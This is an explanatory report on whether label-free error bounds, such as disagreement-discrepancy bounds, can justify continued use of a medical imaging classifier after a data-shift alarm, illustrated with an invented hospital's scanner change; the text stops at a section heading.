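# Can a label-free error bound justify keeping a medical AI device in use after a data-shift alarm?

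## The alarm, the missing labels and the decision to be made

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes. In medicine the cases are usually patients or their images, and often the only two classes are disease present and disease absent. Developers build most classifiers by machine learning, which means fitting the program to past cases whose answers doctors already know. A deployed classifier is one that a hospital runs on its current patients. In March 2025 the United States Food and Drug Administration listed 1,016 medical devices that contain artificial intelligence, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how such systems degrade. Many of these devices are classifiers. The program usually stays as it was when approved, while the patients, machines and treatment guidelines around it change.

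The source data are the cases with known answers used to test the classifier before deployment. Each answer, or label, comes from a reference standard such as a biopsy, an expert reading or later follow-up. The target data are the cases that reach the classifier after something has changed, and at first they have no labels.

Prevalence is the share of cases that have the disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. The error rate is the share of all cases that it gets wrong, and it follows from the other three numbers:

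error rate = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

An invented example will serve from here to the end. A hospital uses a classifier that flags X-ray images for one disease, and it has 20,000 labeled source images. The prevalence is 10%, the sensitivity 90% and the specificity 92.2%, which gives these counts:

| Source images | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
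| Disease present | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Disease absent | 1,404 | 16,596 | 18,000 |

The classifier misses 200 patients and wrongly flags 1,404 healthy people, a total of 1,604 errors in 20,000 images, or about 8%. It gives each image a score and flags the image if the score exceeds a fixed cut-off. A lower cut-off would catch more of the missed patients but also wrongly flag more healthy people.

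### What a shift alarm compares

Statisticians classify data shifts by which part of the distribution changes. Let x be the input (here the image), y the correct answer, p the source distribution and q the target distribution.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change, so p(x) ≠ q(x), but the relation between input and answer stays the same, so p(y|x) = q(y|x). Guan and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic. In a label shift, the share of each class changes, so p(y) ≠ q(y), but diseased patients and healthy patients each look as they did before, so p(x|y) = q(x|y). This can happen in an outbreak or in the yearly flu season, which Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) use as their example in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. In a concept shift,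 the relation itself changes, so p(y|x) ≠ q(y|x), as when a new clinical guideline attaches a different diagnosis to the same findings. Real events may not fit just one of these types. A new scanner changes the look of every image, and it may also change what a given look means about the patient.

A shift detector takes a batch of source inputs and a batch of target inputs and tests whether a single distribution could have produced both. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) wrote this hypothesis as p(x) = q(x) in *Failing Loudly* and compared the main ways of testing it on standard image collections. An image has too many pixels for a direct comparison to work well, so most detectors first condense each image into a short list of numbers, such as the classifier's output scores or the output of a separate network that compresses images. The detector then measures a distance between the two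 batches of lists. To test whether chance alone could produce that distance, one common method pools the images and splits them at random into two groups many times. The p-value is the fraction of splits that give a distance at least as large. If it falls below a preset level, often 0.05, the detector raises a shift alarm.

This procedure uses no labels, so a shift alarm shows that the inputs have changed but gives no information about errors. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) write in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that operators currently track the data because labels are absent or late, and that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. They add that the same shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the classifier's inputs.

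Whether a detector raises an alarm also depends heavily on the number of images. With 20 target images, the best detector that Rabanser and colleagues tried detected large shifts 54% of the time and never detected small ones. With 10,000 images, it detected every large shift and 54% of the small ones. A very small p-value is therefore strong evidence that the inputs changed, but weak evidence that they changed much. A hospital that compares tens of thousands of images should expect alarms over slight differences. Conversely, a pure concept shift doesn't change the inputs, so an input monitor can't detect it, however many errors follow.

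### Benign and harmful shifts

Rabanser and colleagues separated "malignant" shifts, which damage predictive performance, from benign ones, which barely affect it. Because "malignant" has another meaning in medicine, this report uses "harmful" instead. A shift is harmful if it pushes performance outside a limit set beforehand, and benign otherwise.

One of their examples uses photographs of 100 objects, each taken from all sides. They drew the source images from one half of the circle of viewing angles and the target images from the other half. The detector found the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer, and they concluded that it was safe to deploy on the rotated images. They also ran the detector on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets ought to be interchangeable. It raised an alarm there too, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the digit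 6, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Their check for harm classed this shift as harmless.

That check needed labels. They trained a second classifier to tell source images from target images, got the correct answers for the images it most confidently assigned to the target, and measured the original classifier's accuracy on those. Labeling between a hundredth and a thousandth as many images as the target set contained was enough to approximate the target accuracy well. They acknowledged that access to correct answers on demand is a strong assumption, and that without further assumptions there is no limit to the harm a shift can do.

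*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. The study covered 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and its classifier detected 14 findings. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, a detector that combined image features with the classifier's outputs registered the change, with some delay, but the classifier's AUROC stayed roughly level. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.) In a second experiment, Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site. Scores averaged over all findings, including precision and recall, moved by less than 3%, though scores for single findings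 moved more. The COVID result calls for caution because software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can corrupt such labels. AUROC also ignores the cut-off, so it can stay level while a classifier with a fixed cut-off makes more mistakes.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that a data-shift alarm can go off while a device's answers stay almost exactly the same. Showing this required no labels, because the researchers chose changes that would not affect the outputs. A neural network for chest X-rays condenses each image into about a thousand internal numbers, and a last layer turns those into the outputs. Some changes to the internal numbers cancel out in that layer. The researchers applied six such changes, none of which altered any output by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A monitor of the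 internal numbers raised the alarm all six times, while a monitor of the outputs never did. The researchers also tested two classifiers on 30 simulated image changes, such as blur, noise and rotation. The monitor of the internal numbers raised the alarm in 97% of cases and the monitor of the outputs in 52%. Both classifiers fell short of the quality level the researchers had set in advance, but two others that met it showed the same pattern. The simulated changes don't represent any particular hospital, but the result from the six cancelling changes doesn't depend on them.

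Alarms of this kind also occur in routine use. In mid-2023 the monitoring system at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, detected a shift in an input to a model that predicts hospital admissions. The input, one of 48, was the patient's last result on a blood test for lactate dehydrogenase. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes the case and implies that this input had too little weight in the model to matter. That inference rests on the model's structure, and the paper gives no error rate from before or after the shift.

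So some alarms are benign, but experiments in which the researchers choose the shifts cannot show how common they are. The evidence on new scanners, the event in the invented hospital, is less comforting. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system would have recalled 6.3% of women for further tests when the images came from an older machine, and 10.9% when they came from a newer machine by the same manufacturer. Under 2% of the women in the study had cancer, so most of the extra recalls were almost certainly false. When the researchers ran the system silently at two current screening services, it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The area under the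 curve was 0.98 in both the old and the new data.

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, found the same thing with a different mammography classifier. On one unfamiliar make of scanner, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.295, and realigning the scores to the old distribution, without labels, raised it to 0.651. On two other makes, realignment left the index almost unchanged, at around 0.60 and 0.64, though the balance between sensitivity and specificity had moved there too. The alarm alone would not have shown that the classifier performed much worse on the first make than on the other two.

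### Why the labels are missing

Labels would settle the question, but in medicine they come late. Britain invites women for breast screening every three years, and Kelly and colleagues waited up to 39 months for outcomes. Of the 2,001 cancers in their data, screening found 876 at the time, 336 surfaced between screening rounds and 789 were found at the next round, so the earliest available labels would have missed more than half. The system's sensitivity was 91.3% when counting only the cancers that screening found at the time, but 54.1% against the full follow-up. During the live test, the researchers had no outcomes yet, so they used the recall rate as a stand-in and adjusted the cut-off after about two weeks.

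Some labels never arrive because patients move away or do not return. Kelly and colleagues, for example, had to leave out women without a later negative screen. Other labels cost too much, because an expert must read the image again and a hospital cannot pay for that month after month. Dolin and colleagues describe labels after deployment as "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Where a radiologist still reads every image, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests using the final report as a substitute label. This label includes the radiologist's own errors, and it is not available if the device works alone. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that the usual audits of disagreement between readers then become impossible, and proposes that radiologists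 read a random sample of the images that the software passed as normal.

### Four responses to an alarm

The people responsible for the device can continue, continue with restrictions, collect labels, or suspend it.

Continuing means using the classifier exactly as before. This does no harm if the shift is benign, but if it is harmful, the hospital has made a false clearance (judging a harmful shift benign), and the extra errors affect patients until somebody notices.

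Restricting the device's use keeps part of its benefit. The hospital might use the classifier only on images from the old scanner, or require a radiologist to read every image the classifier passes as normal. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review of governance, lists restriction alongside recalibration, retraining and withdrawal, and ties the choice to the level of risk.

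Collecting labels, or targeted labeling, means obtaining the correct answers for a chosen sample of target cases. For microscope slides, *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* recommends a shortcut, which is to scan the same slides on the old and new machines and compare the algorithm's outputs. The guide nevertheless treats a new scanner model as a "major change" that calls for comprehensive re-validation. The shortcut is harder to use for X-rays, because a second exposure gives the patient a second dose of radiation. The hospital must also decide what happens to patients while it waits for the labels, so in practice it always combines collecting labels with one of the other three options.

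Suspending the classifier protects patients from its new errors but also removes whatever benefit it was providing, which can be large. In simulations by Kelly and colleagues, replacing the second human reader with the AI system cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%.

Recalibrating or retraining goes beyond these four, because it replaces the classifier. The hospital then has to establish how good the new classifier is, which the source test of the old one does not measure directly.

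In the invented hospital, the radiology department replaces its scanner. The monitor compares 20,000 new, unlabeled images with the 20,000 source images and raises a shift alarm. The hospital had already set an acceptance threshold of 12%, the highest target error at which use may continue. On 20,000 images that allows 2,400 errors, about 800 more than the classifier made on the source data. Staff can count the target images the classifier flags, but without labels they can't tell how many flags are wrong or how many patients it missed. Regulators expect somebody to monitor the device. Some methods use these same images to compute an upper bound on the target error without target labels. If such a bound is below 12%, the hospital has to decide whether that justifies continuing to use the device while the labels are still months away.

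## What a label-free upper bound certifies

Suppose one of these methods gives the hospital a figure of 11.9% for the new scanner. Before comparing it with the 12% threshold, the hospital has to know whether the figure is an estimate of the target error or an upper bound on it, and which assumptions the calculation relies on.

### Estimates and upper bounds

An estimate should be close to the true error, but it can miss in either direction. An upper bound should almost never be below the true error, though it can be far above it and still be valid. If the true error is 13%, an estimate of 9% may be an ordinary miss, but an upper bound of 9% means that either the sample was unlucky or an assumption behind the bound was false.

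Most label-free methods produce estimates, and many of these start from the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it outputs with each answer. In a typical method, average thresholded confidence, the hospital sets a confidence threshold so that the number of source images below it equals the number the classifier got wrong, here 1,604 of 20,000. It then counts the new images below the same threshold. If there are 1,800 of them, the estimated target error is 9%. Another method, difference of confidences, adds the drop in average confidence between the old and new images to the source error. Both methods work only if confidence relates to accuracy on the new scanner as it did on the old one. If the classifier makes more mistakes on the new images but remains just as confident, the estimates don't rise.

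Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested four such estimates on 11 collections of images, which included photographs, satellite pictures and tumor slides. When classifiers trained to make source and target data look alike were excluded, average thresholded confidence missed the true error by 6.7 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the true error stayed at or below the estimate on only 29% of the shifts. The estimates also fell further below the true error as that error grew.

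The obvious fix is to add a safety margin to the estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this by fitting the margin on all collections but one and applying it to the one left out. For average thresholded confidence, a margin meant to cover 95% of the shifts covered 94%. On the shifts it missed, the estimate plus the margin was still almost 9 points below the true error on average. The margin also assumes that the next shift resembles the ones in the collections.

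### The form of the guarantee

Every label-free upper bound has the same logical form:

If assumption A holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the target error is at most U.

The hospital computes U and chooses the risk δ (delta) beforehand, often 5% or 1%. Its images are a sample of those that the two scanners could have produced, and another month would have given a slightly different sample and a slightly different U. If A holds, U falls below the true error for at most a share δ of such samples. The risk δ does not include the chance that A is false.

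No method can do without A altogether. An unlabeled image could have either answer, so 20,000 of them could have any list of 20,000 answers, including one that makes the classifier wrong every time. Rosenfeld and Garg say that bounding the error under a shift is impossible without assumptions. Continuous monitoring has the same problem. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out that monitors without any labels can limit their false alarms only by assuming that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. The paper's own method uses a small labeled sample to avoid that assumption.

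A low U is therefore only as good as the assumption that produced it, and two bounds of 11.9% can differ greatly in value.

### Deriving the disagreement discrepancy bound

Rosenfeld and Garg's bound has a short proof and an assumption that is easy to state. Here h is the deployed classifier and y* is the true labeling rule, which gives every image its correct answer. For any two rules a and b, d_S(a, b) is the share of source cases on which they give different answers, and d_T(a, b) is the same share for target cases. An error is a disagreement with y*, so the source error of h is d_S(h, y*) and its target error is d_T(h, y*).

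The disagreement discrepancy is how much more often two rules disagree on target data than on source data:

Δ(a, b) = d_T(a, b) − d_S(a, b)

It can be negative. From the definition it follows at once that

d_T(h, y*) = d_S(h, y*) + Δ(h, y*)

The target error equals the source error plus the discrepancy Δ(h, y*) between the classifier h and the truth y*. This equation holds for every shift because it only adds and subtracts the same quantity. It doesn't help yet, because nobody can compute Δ(h, y*) without the correct answers for the target images.

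The next step replaces the unknown rule with a known one. Let c be a critic, a second classifier that agrees with h on source data as far as possible and disagrees with it on target data as far as possible. The critic is a program, so the hospital can run it on every image and count its disagreements with h without any labels. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic reaches at least as large a discrepancy as the truth does:

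Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, c)

If so, the target error is at most d_S(h, y*) + Δ(h, c), and the hospital can measure everything in that sum.

There is reason to believe the assumption because the critic comes from a deliberate search for a rule that makes the classifier fail on the new images, whereas nobody chose the true rule for that purpose, and developers fitted the classifier to it. If the search covers enough rules, it should find one under which the classifier does at least as badly as it does under the true rule. Rosenfeld and Garg search among linear critics, which multiply each of the neural network's internal numbers for an image by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off. They cite earlier work in which linear rules of this kind, fitted to a network's internal numbers, remained accurate on shifted data.

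This is an argument from simplicity. An earlier version of the paper states that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels implies a low target error, then the error is more likely to be low than the true rule is to be very complicated. That seems a reasonable assumption for photographs of animals. It is less obvious that a simple rule based on the network's internal numbers gives the correct diagnosis when a disease has faint early signs and the images come from a scanner that is new to the network.

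The assumption is also equivalent to the conclusion up to sampling error, as Rosenfeld and Garg remark. If the critic's discrepancy is two percentage points, then assuming that the true labels have no larger discrepancy amounts to assuming that the shift raised the error by no more than two points. The method gives a reason to believe this, because it searched for a simple rule with a larger discrepancy and found none, but that reason is only as strong as the search. The hospital can check the assumption once the target labels arrive, but by then it no longer needs the bound.

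The derivation assumes that a single rule, y*, is correct on both source and target, which rules out the concept shift that a new scanner may bring. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, give a more general bound. They define y* as the rule with the smallest combined error on source and target, and they add that error, λ, to the bound. Computing λ requires target labels, so they follow Rosenfeld and Garg and set it to zero. A hospital that uses the published formula also sets λ to zero, whether or not it realizes this.

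Older bounds also rely on a search for disagreement, but they are useless when the new scanner's images are easy to recognize. They measure how well some rule, or pair of rules, can tell source from target, so such images push the measure to its maximum and the bound on the error to 100% or more, however well the classifier performs on them. The critic must agree with h on the source data, so an easily recognizable scanner doesn't by itself raise the disagreement discrepancy. In an example that Rosenfeld and Garg draw, source and target are completely separate and the older measures are at their maximum, but the new bound on the error is still about 50%. In another, a simple rule would make every target answer wrong, and the new bound is correctly 100%.

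### The sampling term

The hospital has only samples, so it must allow for chance. The measured source error plus the measured discrepancy equals a sum over the n_S source images and n_T target images. Each source image contributes 1/n_S if the classifier is wrong and the critic agrees with it, −1/n_S if the classifier is right and the critic disagrees, and 0 otherwise. Each target image contributes 1/n_T if the classifier and the critic disagree, and 0 otherwise.

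Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such a total strays from its expected value. It needs only the width of the range within which each image can move the total, which is 2/n_S for a source image and 1/n_T for a target image. The probability that the expected value exceeds the total by t or more is at most

exp( −2t² / (4/n_S + 1/n_T) )

Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the sampling term, and with it the whole bound:

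target error ≤ measured source error + measured discrepancy + √[ (n_S + 4n_T) · log(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T) ]

The logarithm is natural. The factor 4 arises because a source image can raise or lower the total, which doubles the range of its contribution, and the inequality squares the ranges. Reducing the sampling term by a given amount therefore takes four times as many source images as target images.

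The inequality requires the images to be independent draws. Several images of one patient are not independent, so a hospital with many repeat visits has a smaller effective sample size than the number of images in its archive. The target images must also represent the patients the hospital will apply the result to, so a bound from this spring's images does not cover another change in the autumn.

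### How to train the critic

For a classifier with two classes, training a critic is surprisingly ordinary. The hospital takes a set of source images and attaches to each the answer that the classifier gave, right or wrong. It takes a set of target images and attaches to each the opposite of the classifier's answer. Then it fits a linear rule to the combined set with logistic regression, the textbook method for yes-or-no answers, giving the two halves equal weight. In symbols, training minimizes

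average over source images of loss(c(x), h(x)) + average over target images of loss(c(x), opposite of h(x))

where the loss is small if the critic assigns high probability to the attached answer. The smooth loss stands in for a plain count of disagreements, because a count jumps in steps and gives the fitting procedure no direction in which to improve. No correct answers enter at this stage, not even for the source images. The hospital needs those only to measure the source error.

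The proof assumes the critic is fixed before the hospital counts disagreements, so the hospital must train it on some images and count disagreements on others. Rosenfeld and Garg trained critics from several starting points and with several settings, and kept the one with the largest discrepancy on the held-out images. Choosing the largest can only raise the bound, so the choice is conservative.

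The errors that matter here are bounds that come out too low, which happens when a badly trained critic finds too little disagreement. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, the loss Rosenfeld and Garg used can miss the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, their corrected loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of cases, and whenever the older loss fell short, its bound was deceptively tight. With two classes the losses are mathematically the same, so this problem doesn't affect the X-ray classifier, but it would apply to a device that sorts patients into five grades of severity.

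The bound also depends on what the critic may look at. Rosenfeld and Garg gave some critics the network's full list of internal numbers and others only its final outputs, one number per class. With the full list, the bound differed from the true error by 28 percentage points on average and was nearly always too high. With only the outputs, the average difference fell to 15 points, but the bound held slightly less often. When they kept only the few combinations of internal numbers that vary most, the bounds fell further, and at some point many dropped below the true error because the critics had become too weak to find the damage from the shift.

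A critic quickly learns to agree with the classifier on source images when the list of numbers it works from is rich enough. Slow, erratic learning is a partial warning sign that the list is too poor. Rosenfeld and Garg turned this pattern into a score that roughly tracked how tight and how safe the bound was, though they call the score far from perfect.

### The new scanner in numbers

A linear critic whose only input is the hypothetical classifier's score is in effect a second cut-off on that score. If the classifier flags images that score above 0.50 and the critic flags those above 0.45, they disagree on every image in between. If 600 of the 20,000 source images (3%) and 1,000 of the 20,000 target images (5%) fall into that gap, the discrepancy is 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02.

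A discrepancy this small is compatible with the strong data-shift alarm, because a detector may recognize the new scanner from its noise or contrast alone. A cruder detector could guess "new scanner" when the classifier and critic disagree and "old scanner" when they agree. With equal numbers of images from each scanner, it would be right in a share (1 + Δ)/2 of cases, here 51%, which is barely better than chance. The images have changed, but not much in ways that would make a rule of this kind give wrong answers.

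With a source error of 0.08 and δ at 0.05, the sampling term for 20,000 images on each side is 0.019, and the bound is

0.08 + 0.02 + 0.019 = 0.119

That is below 12%, so the device passes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The table keeps the source error and the discrepancy fixed and varies the other quantities. All the images in the table are held out, so the hospital must have trained its critic on different images.

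| Source images | Target images | δ | Sampling term | Bound | 12% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.119 | passes |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.124 | fails |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.127 | fails |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.139 | fails |
| 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.135 | fails |
| 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.117 | passes |

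A hospital that has no other images and uses half of its 20,000 to train the critic and half to count falls in the third row and fails. A hospital that prefers a risk of 1%, the level Rosenfeld and Garg used in their experiments, fails on the same data that pass at 5%. A hospital with 5,000 labeled source images can't get below 12% however many new images it collects, because the source sample alone contributes more than three points.

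The device has not become better or worse in any of these rows. The failures at 5,000 images show only that the sample is too small to support a bound below 12%, not that the shift is harmful.

With unlimited images on both sides, the sampling term vanishes and the bound converges to 0.10. The bound still depends on the assumption that the truth has no larger discrepancy than the critic, and more unlabeled images don't make that assumption any more certain. For example, two hospitals could have identical images and identical scores but different error rates on the new scanner. The classifier's error is 9% at the first hospital. It is 20% at the second, because the new machine smooths away a faint sign of early disease and many sick patients now get very low scores. A critic that only moves the cut-off a little doesn't change the predictions for those patients. Both hospitals compute a bound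 of 0.119, and a million more unlabeled images at each would only lower it to 0.117, but a few hundred labels would tell the hospitals apart.

More images do help with one part of the assumption. Training finds only an approximation to the best linear critic, and Rosenfeld and Garg show that the gap narrows as the samples grow. But whether even the best linear critic has at least as large a disagreement discrepancy as the true labels depends on the disease and the scanner.

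Doubt about the assumption can add more risk than sampling error. If the hospital's staff think the assumption is 90% likely to hold and δ is 0.05, the chance that the true error exceeds the bound can be as high as 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1, or 14.5%. Using more images to push δ toward zero lowers this figure only toward 10%. To lower it further, the staff would need a reason to trust the assumption more, and unlabeled images don't provide one.

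### A tighter version and its price

An average gap of 15 points between the bound and the true error is large for a hospital whose threshold is only four points above its source error. Part of the gap in those experiments came from small samples. Some target sets had as few as 68 images, for which the sampling term alone exceeds 18 points at a δ of 1%. Mishra and Liu attribute another part to how the critic is trained, and their overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) is meant to remove that part.

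Suppose that an image from the old scanner and one from the new scanner are nearly identical. Training pushes the critic to agree with the classifier on the old image and disagree on the new one, but the critic can't do both. On artificial data, Mishra and Liu found that as the overlap between source and target grew, the critics began to disagree with the classifier on source images too. The critics also kept disagreeing on many target images that looked just like source images. The resulting bounds were higher than necessary.

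ODD first trains a third program, a domain classifier, to estimate the probability that an image comes from the target rather than the source. The critic then starts as a copy of the deployed classifier and trains as before, except that each target image's disagreement loss is multiplied by that probability. An image plainly from the new scanner counts almost fully, while one that could equally have come from the old scanner counts half, so the agreement loss on similar source images outweighs its disagreement loss. The hospital then measures the discrepancy on held-out images and adds the same sampling term.

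The theory behind this splits the discrepancy into two parts, one for the region where source and target overlap and one for the rest. The critic's discrepancy must be at least as large as that of the true labels only outside the overlap, which is a slightly weaker assumption. Inside the overlap, Mishra and Liu add the assumption that the classifier's mistakes make up no larger a share of the target data than of the source data. They reason that the classifier was trained on many such images, so it should do no worse on them. In their artificial data, the difference between the two shares did stay close to zero. They also state that, for a given critic, the new bound is no tighter in theory than the old one. The gain comes from training a less pessimistic critic.

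On the real image collections, excluding classifiers trained to blur source and target together, ODD reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points for critics that used the network's outputs, but it also lost some coverage. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier, whose probabilities aren't guaranteed to be accurate, sometimes overstates the overlap, which makes the critic agree more than it should.

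ODD's effect depends on how different the new images look. If the domain classifier recognizes nearly all of them as new, the weights are close to 1 and ODD reduces to the original method. If it recognizes few, ODD can change whether the device passes. In the third row of the table, with 10,000 images on each side, the bound is 0.127. If the ODD critic's discrepancy were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the bound would be 0.117 and the device would pass. That change would come from accepting one more assumption, not from learning anything new about the patients, so the hospital should be able to say why the assumption is plausible for this scanner.

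### Two other kinds of bound

Optimal-transport bounds measure how far the source data would have to move to match the target data, and they require the loss to change only gradually as the input changes. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), for example, limits the gap between source and target error to that distance times a constant for how fast the loss can change. Reweighting methods such as *Mandoline* (2021) sort the cases into groups, measure the source error in each, and average these errors in the proportions found in the target data. This works only if the groups capture the part of the shift that affects errors. Turning the resulting estimate into a bound requires a margin for sampling error. In the X-ray case the natural grouping would be by scanner, but none of the hospital's labeled images came from the new one.

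## What "benign" has to mean: total error, missed disease and subgroups

Suppose the assumption behind the hospital's bound is true, and the classifier gets at most 11.9% of the new scanner's images wrong. The shift could still do serious harm. Total error counts a missed disease and a false alarm equally, and it averages over all patients, so a small gain in accuracy for many can hide a large loss for a few.

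To call a shift benign, the hospital has to name a measure, a group of patients and a limit, as in "sensitivity among patients under 50 is at least 85%". The limit can be a fixed level, such as the hospital's 12%, or a largest acceptable drop from performance before deployment, and Dolin and colleagues give a separate test for each. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) use a drop. They call a classifier suitable for new data if its accuracy there is no more than a preset margin below its accuracy on its test data. They measure accuracy over all cases, and they say that their work does not cover safety-critical uses in which the worst cases matter.

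A shift can be benign for one measure and harmful for another. If a new scanner doubles the false alarms but the classifier still finds every sick patient it found before, the shift is benign for sensitivity but harmful for specificity, because more healthy people are called back unnecessarily.

### How many sick patients a low total error can hide

On the old scanner, the classifier had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92.2%. At those rates, among 20,000 images, 2,000 of them from sick patients, it would miss 200 sick patients and wrongly flag 1,404 healthy people, making 1,604 errors. If the new scanner lowered sensitivity to 50% and raised specificity to 96.7%, the classifier would miss 1,000 sick patients and wrongly flag 594 healthy people at the same prevalence, making 1,594 errors. Total error would fall slightly, but 800 more sick patients would go unflagged.

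At a prevalence of 10%, even a program that never flags anybody would meet the hospital's 12% error limit, because it is wrong about 10% of the images.

The general rule takes one line of arithmetic. Let U be the bound on total error and p the prevalence in the target data. Every missed patient is an error, so missed patients make up at most a share U of all images. Sick patients make up a share p. Therefore

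share of sick patients missed ≤ U / p

With U = 0.119 and p = 0.10, the right-hand side is 1.19, which gives no useful limit because the miss rate can't exceed 1. To guarantee a sensitivity of 85%, the hospital would need missed patients to make up at most 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 of all images, and so a U of at most 0.015. The classifier's source error is 0.08, and the critic method can hardly produce a bound below the source error, because a critic that copies the classifier has a discrepancy of zero and the critic is trained to increase it.

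The same arithmetic gives a useful limit for healthy patients because they make up 90% of all patients. At most 0.119 / 0.90 = 13.2% of them get a false positive, so specificity is at least 86.8%. When a disease is rare, a bound on total error mostly limits mistakes about people who don't have it.

The hospital can do better than U / p by also counting flags, which requires no labels. Let r be the share of images that the classifier flags. The flagged images are the sick patients it caught plus the false alarms, and the errors are the sick patients it missed plus the false alarms. Subtracting one from the other removes the false alarms and leaves

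missed patients, as a share of all images = (total error + p − r) / 2 ≤ (U + p − r) / 2

If the classifier flags 16% of the new images, as it did of the old ones, and the prevalence is still 10%, missed patients make up at most 2.95% of the images, so the sensitivity is at least about 70%. This rules out the program that flags nobody, but it is still far below 85%. Guaranteeing 85% would now require a U of 0.09, which is no longer below the source error. The hospital's bound cannot reach 0.09, because it would settle at 0.10 even with unlimited images.

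### The missing prevalence

Both formulas depend on p, the prevalence among the new patients, which the hospital doesn't know because measuring it requires labels. If prevalence were 20% instead of 10%, with the same error bound and share of patients flagged, the guaranteed sensitivity would drop from about 70% to about 60%.

One method does estimate prevalence without target labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the classifier's own answers and its known error rates on source data. With two classes, this amounts to solving the equation for the share of flags:

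p = (r − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

where the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. The classifier may be a poor one, as long as it flags sick and healthy patients at different rates. But the method assumes a pure label shift, so it takes the sensitivity from the source data. That is the number in doubt. Suppose the new scanner smooths away faint signs of disease and sensitivity falls to 60%, while specificity and prevalence stay the same. The classifier then flags 13% of the images instead of 16%, and the formula returns a prevalence of 6.4%. It explains the lost flags by a healthier population, when in fact the classifier is missing 800 sick patients instead of 200. The total error in this case is 11%, which is below both the bound and the threshold.

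*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) relaxes the assumption by allowing the labels and a few inputs to shift together. The hospital would then have to assume that only a few inputs changed, but a new scanner changes every pixel.

Changes in prevalence also make total error hard to compare over time. The classifier with 50% sensitivity and 96.7% specificity is wrong about 4.2% of patients when 2% of them are sick and about 12.6% when 20% are, though the classifier itself is the same. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) concludes that comparing accuracy between samples with different prevalence is generally not meaningful. Total error may therefore stay under its limit only because few patients are sick at the time.

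### Estimating sensitivity directly

Total error doesn't determine sensitivity, so the hospital might try to estimate sensitivity from the unlabeled images. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. Like average thresholded confidence, it adjusts the classifier's confidence to fit the source labels, but it does so separately for each class. A classifier trained on few sick patients tends to be overconfident when it predicts "healthy" and underconfident when it predicts "diseased", and using the same adjustment for both can widen the gap between them.

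The tool was tested on two collections of small photographs with artificially rare classes and on images of skin lesions from several institutions. On average, its estimates were off by 3.1 percentage points for accuracy and 15.8 for sensitivity, compared with 4.9 and 19.4 for the best earlier method. One of the photograph collections has 100 classes, which makes the task harder than a yes-or-no diagnosis. But even on the collection with ten classes, the sensitivity estimate was off by about 9.5 points, so a classifier with an estimated sensitivity of 90% could easily find only 80% of sick patients.

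Li and colleagues say the tool should work best when the labels still mean the same thing, the patients come from a similar population, and the prevalence is about the same. They describe carrying the adjustment over to new data as "an assumption, not a guarantee", and recommend a small labeled sample if the shift may have changed how confidence relates to correctness.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

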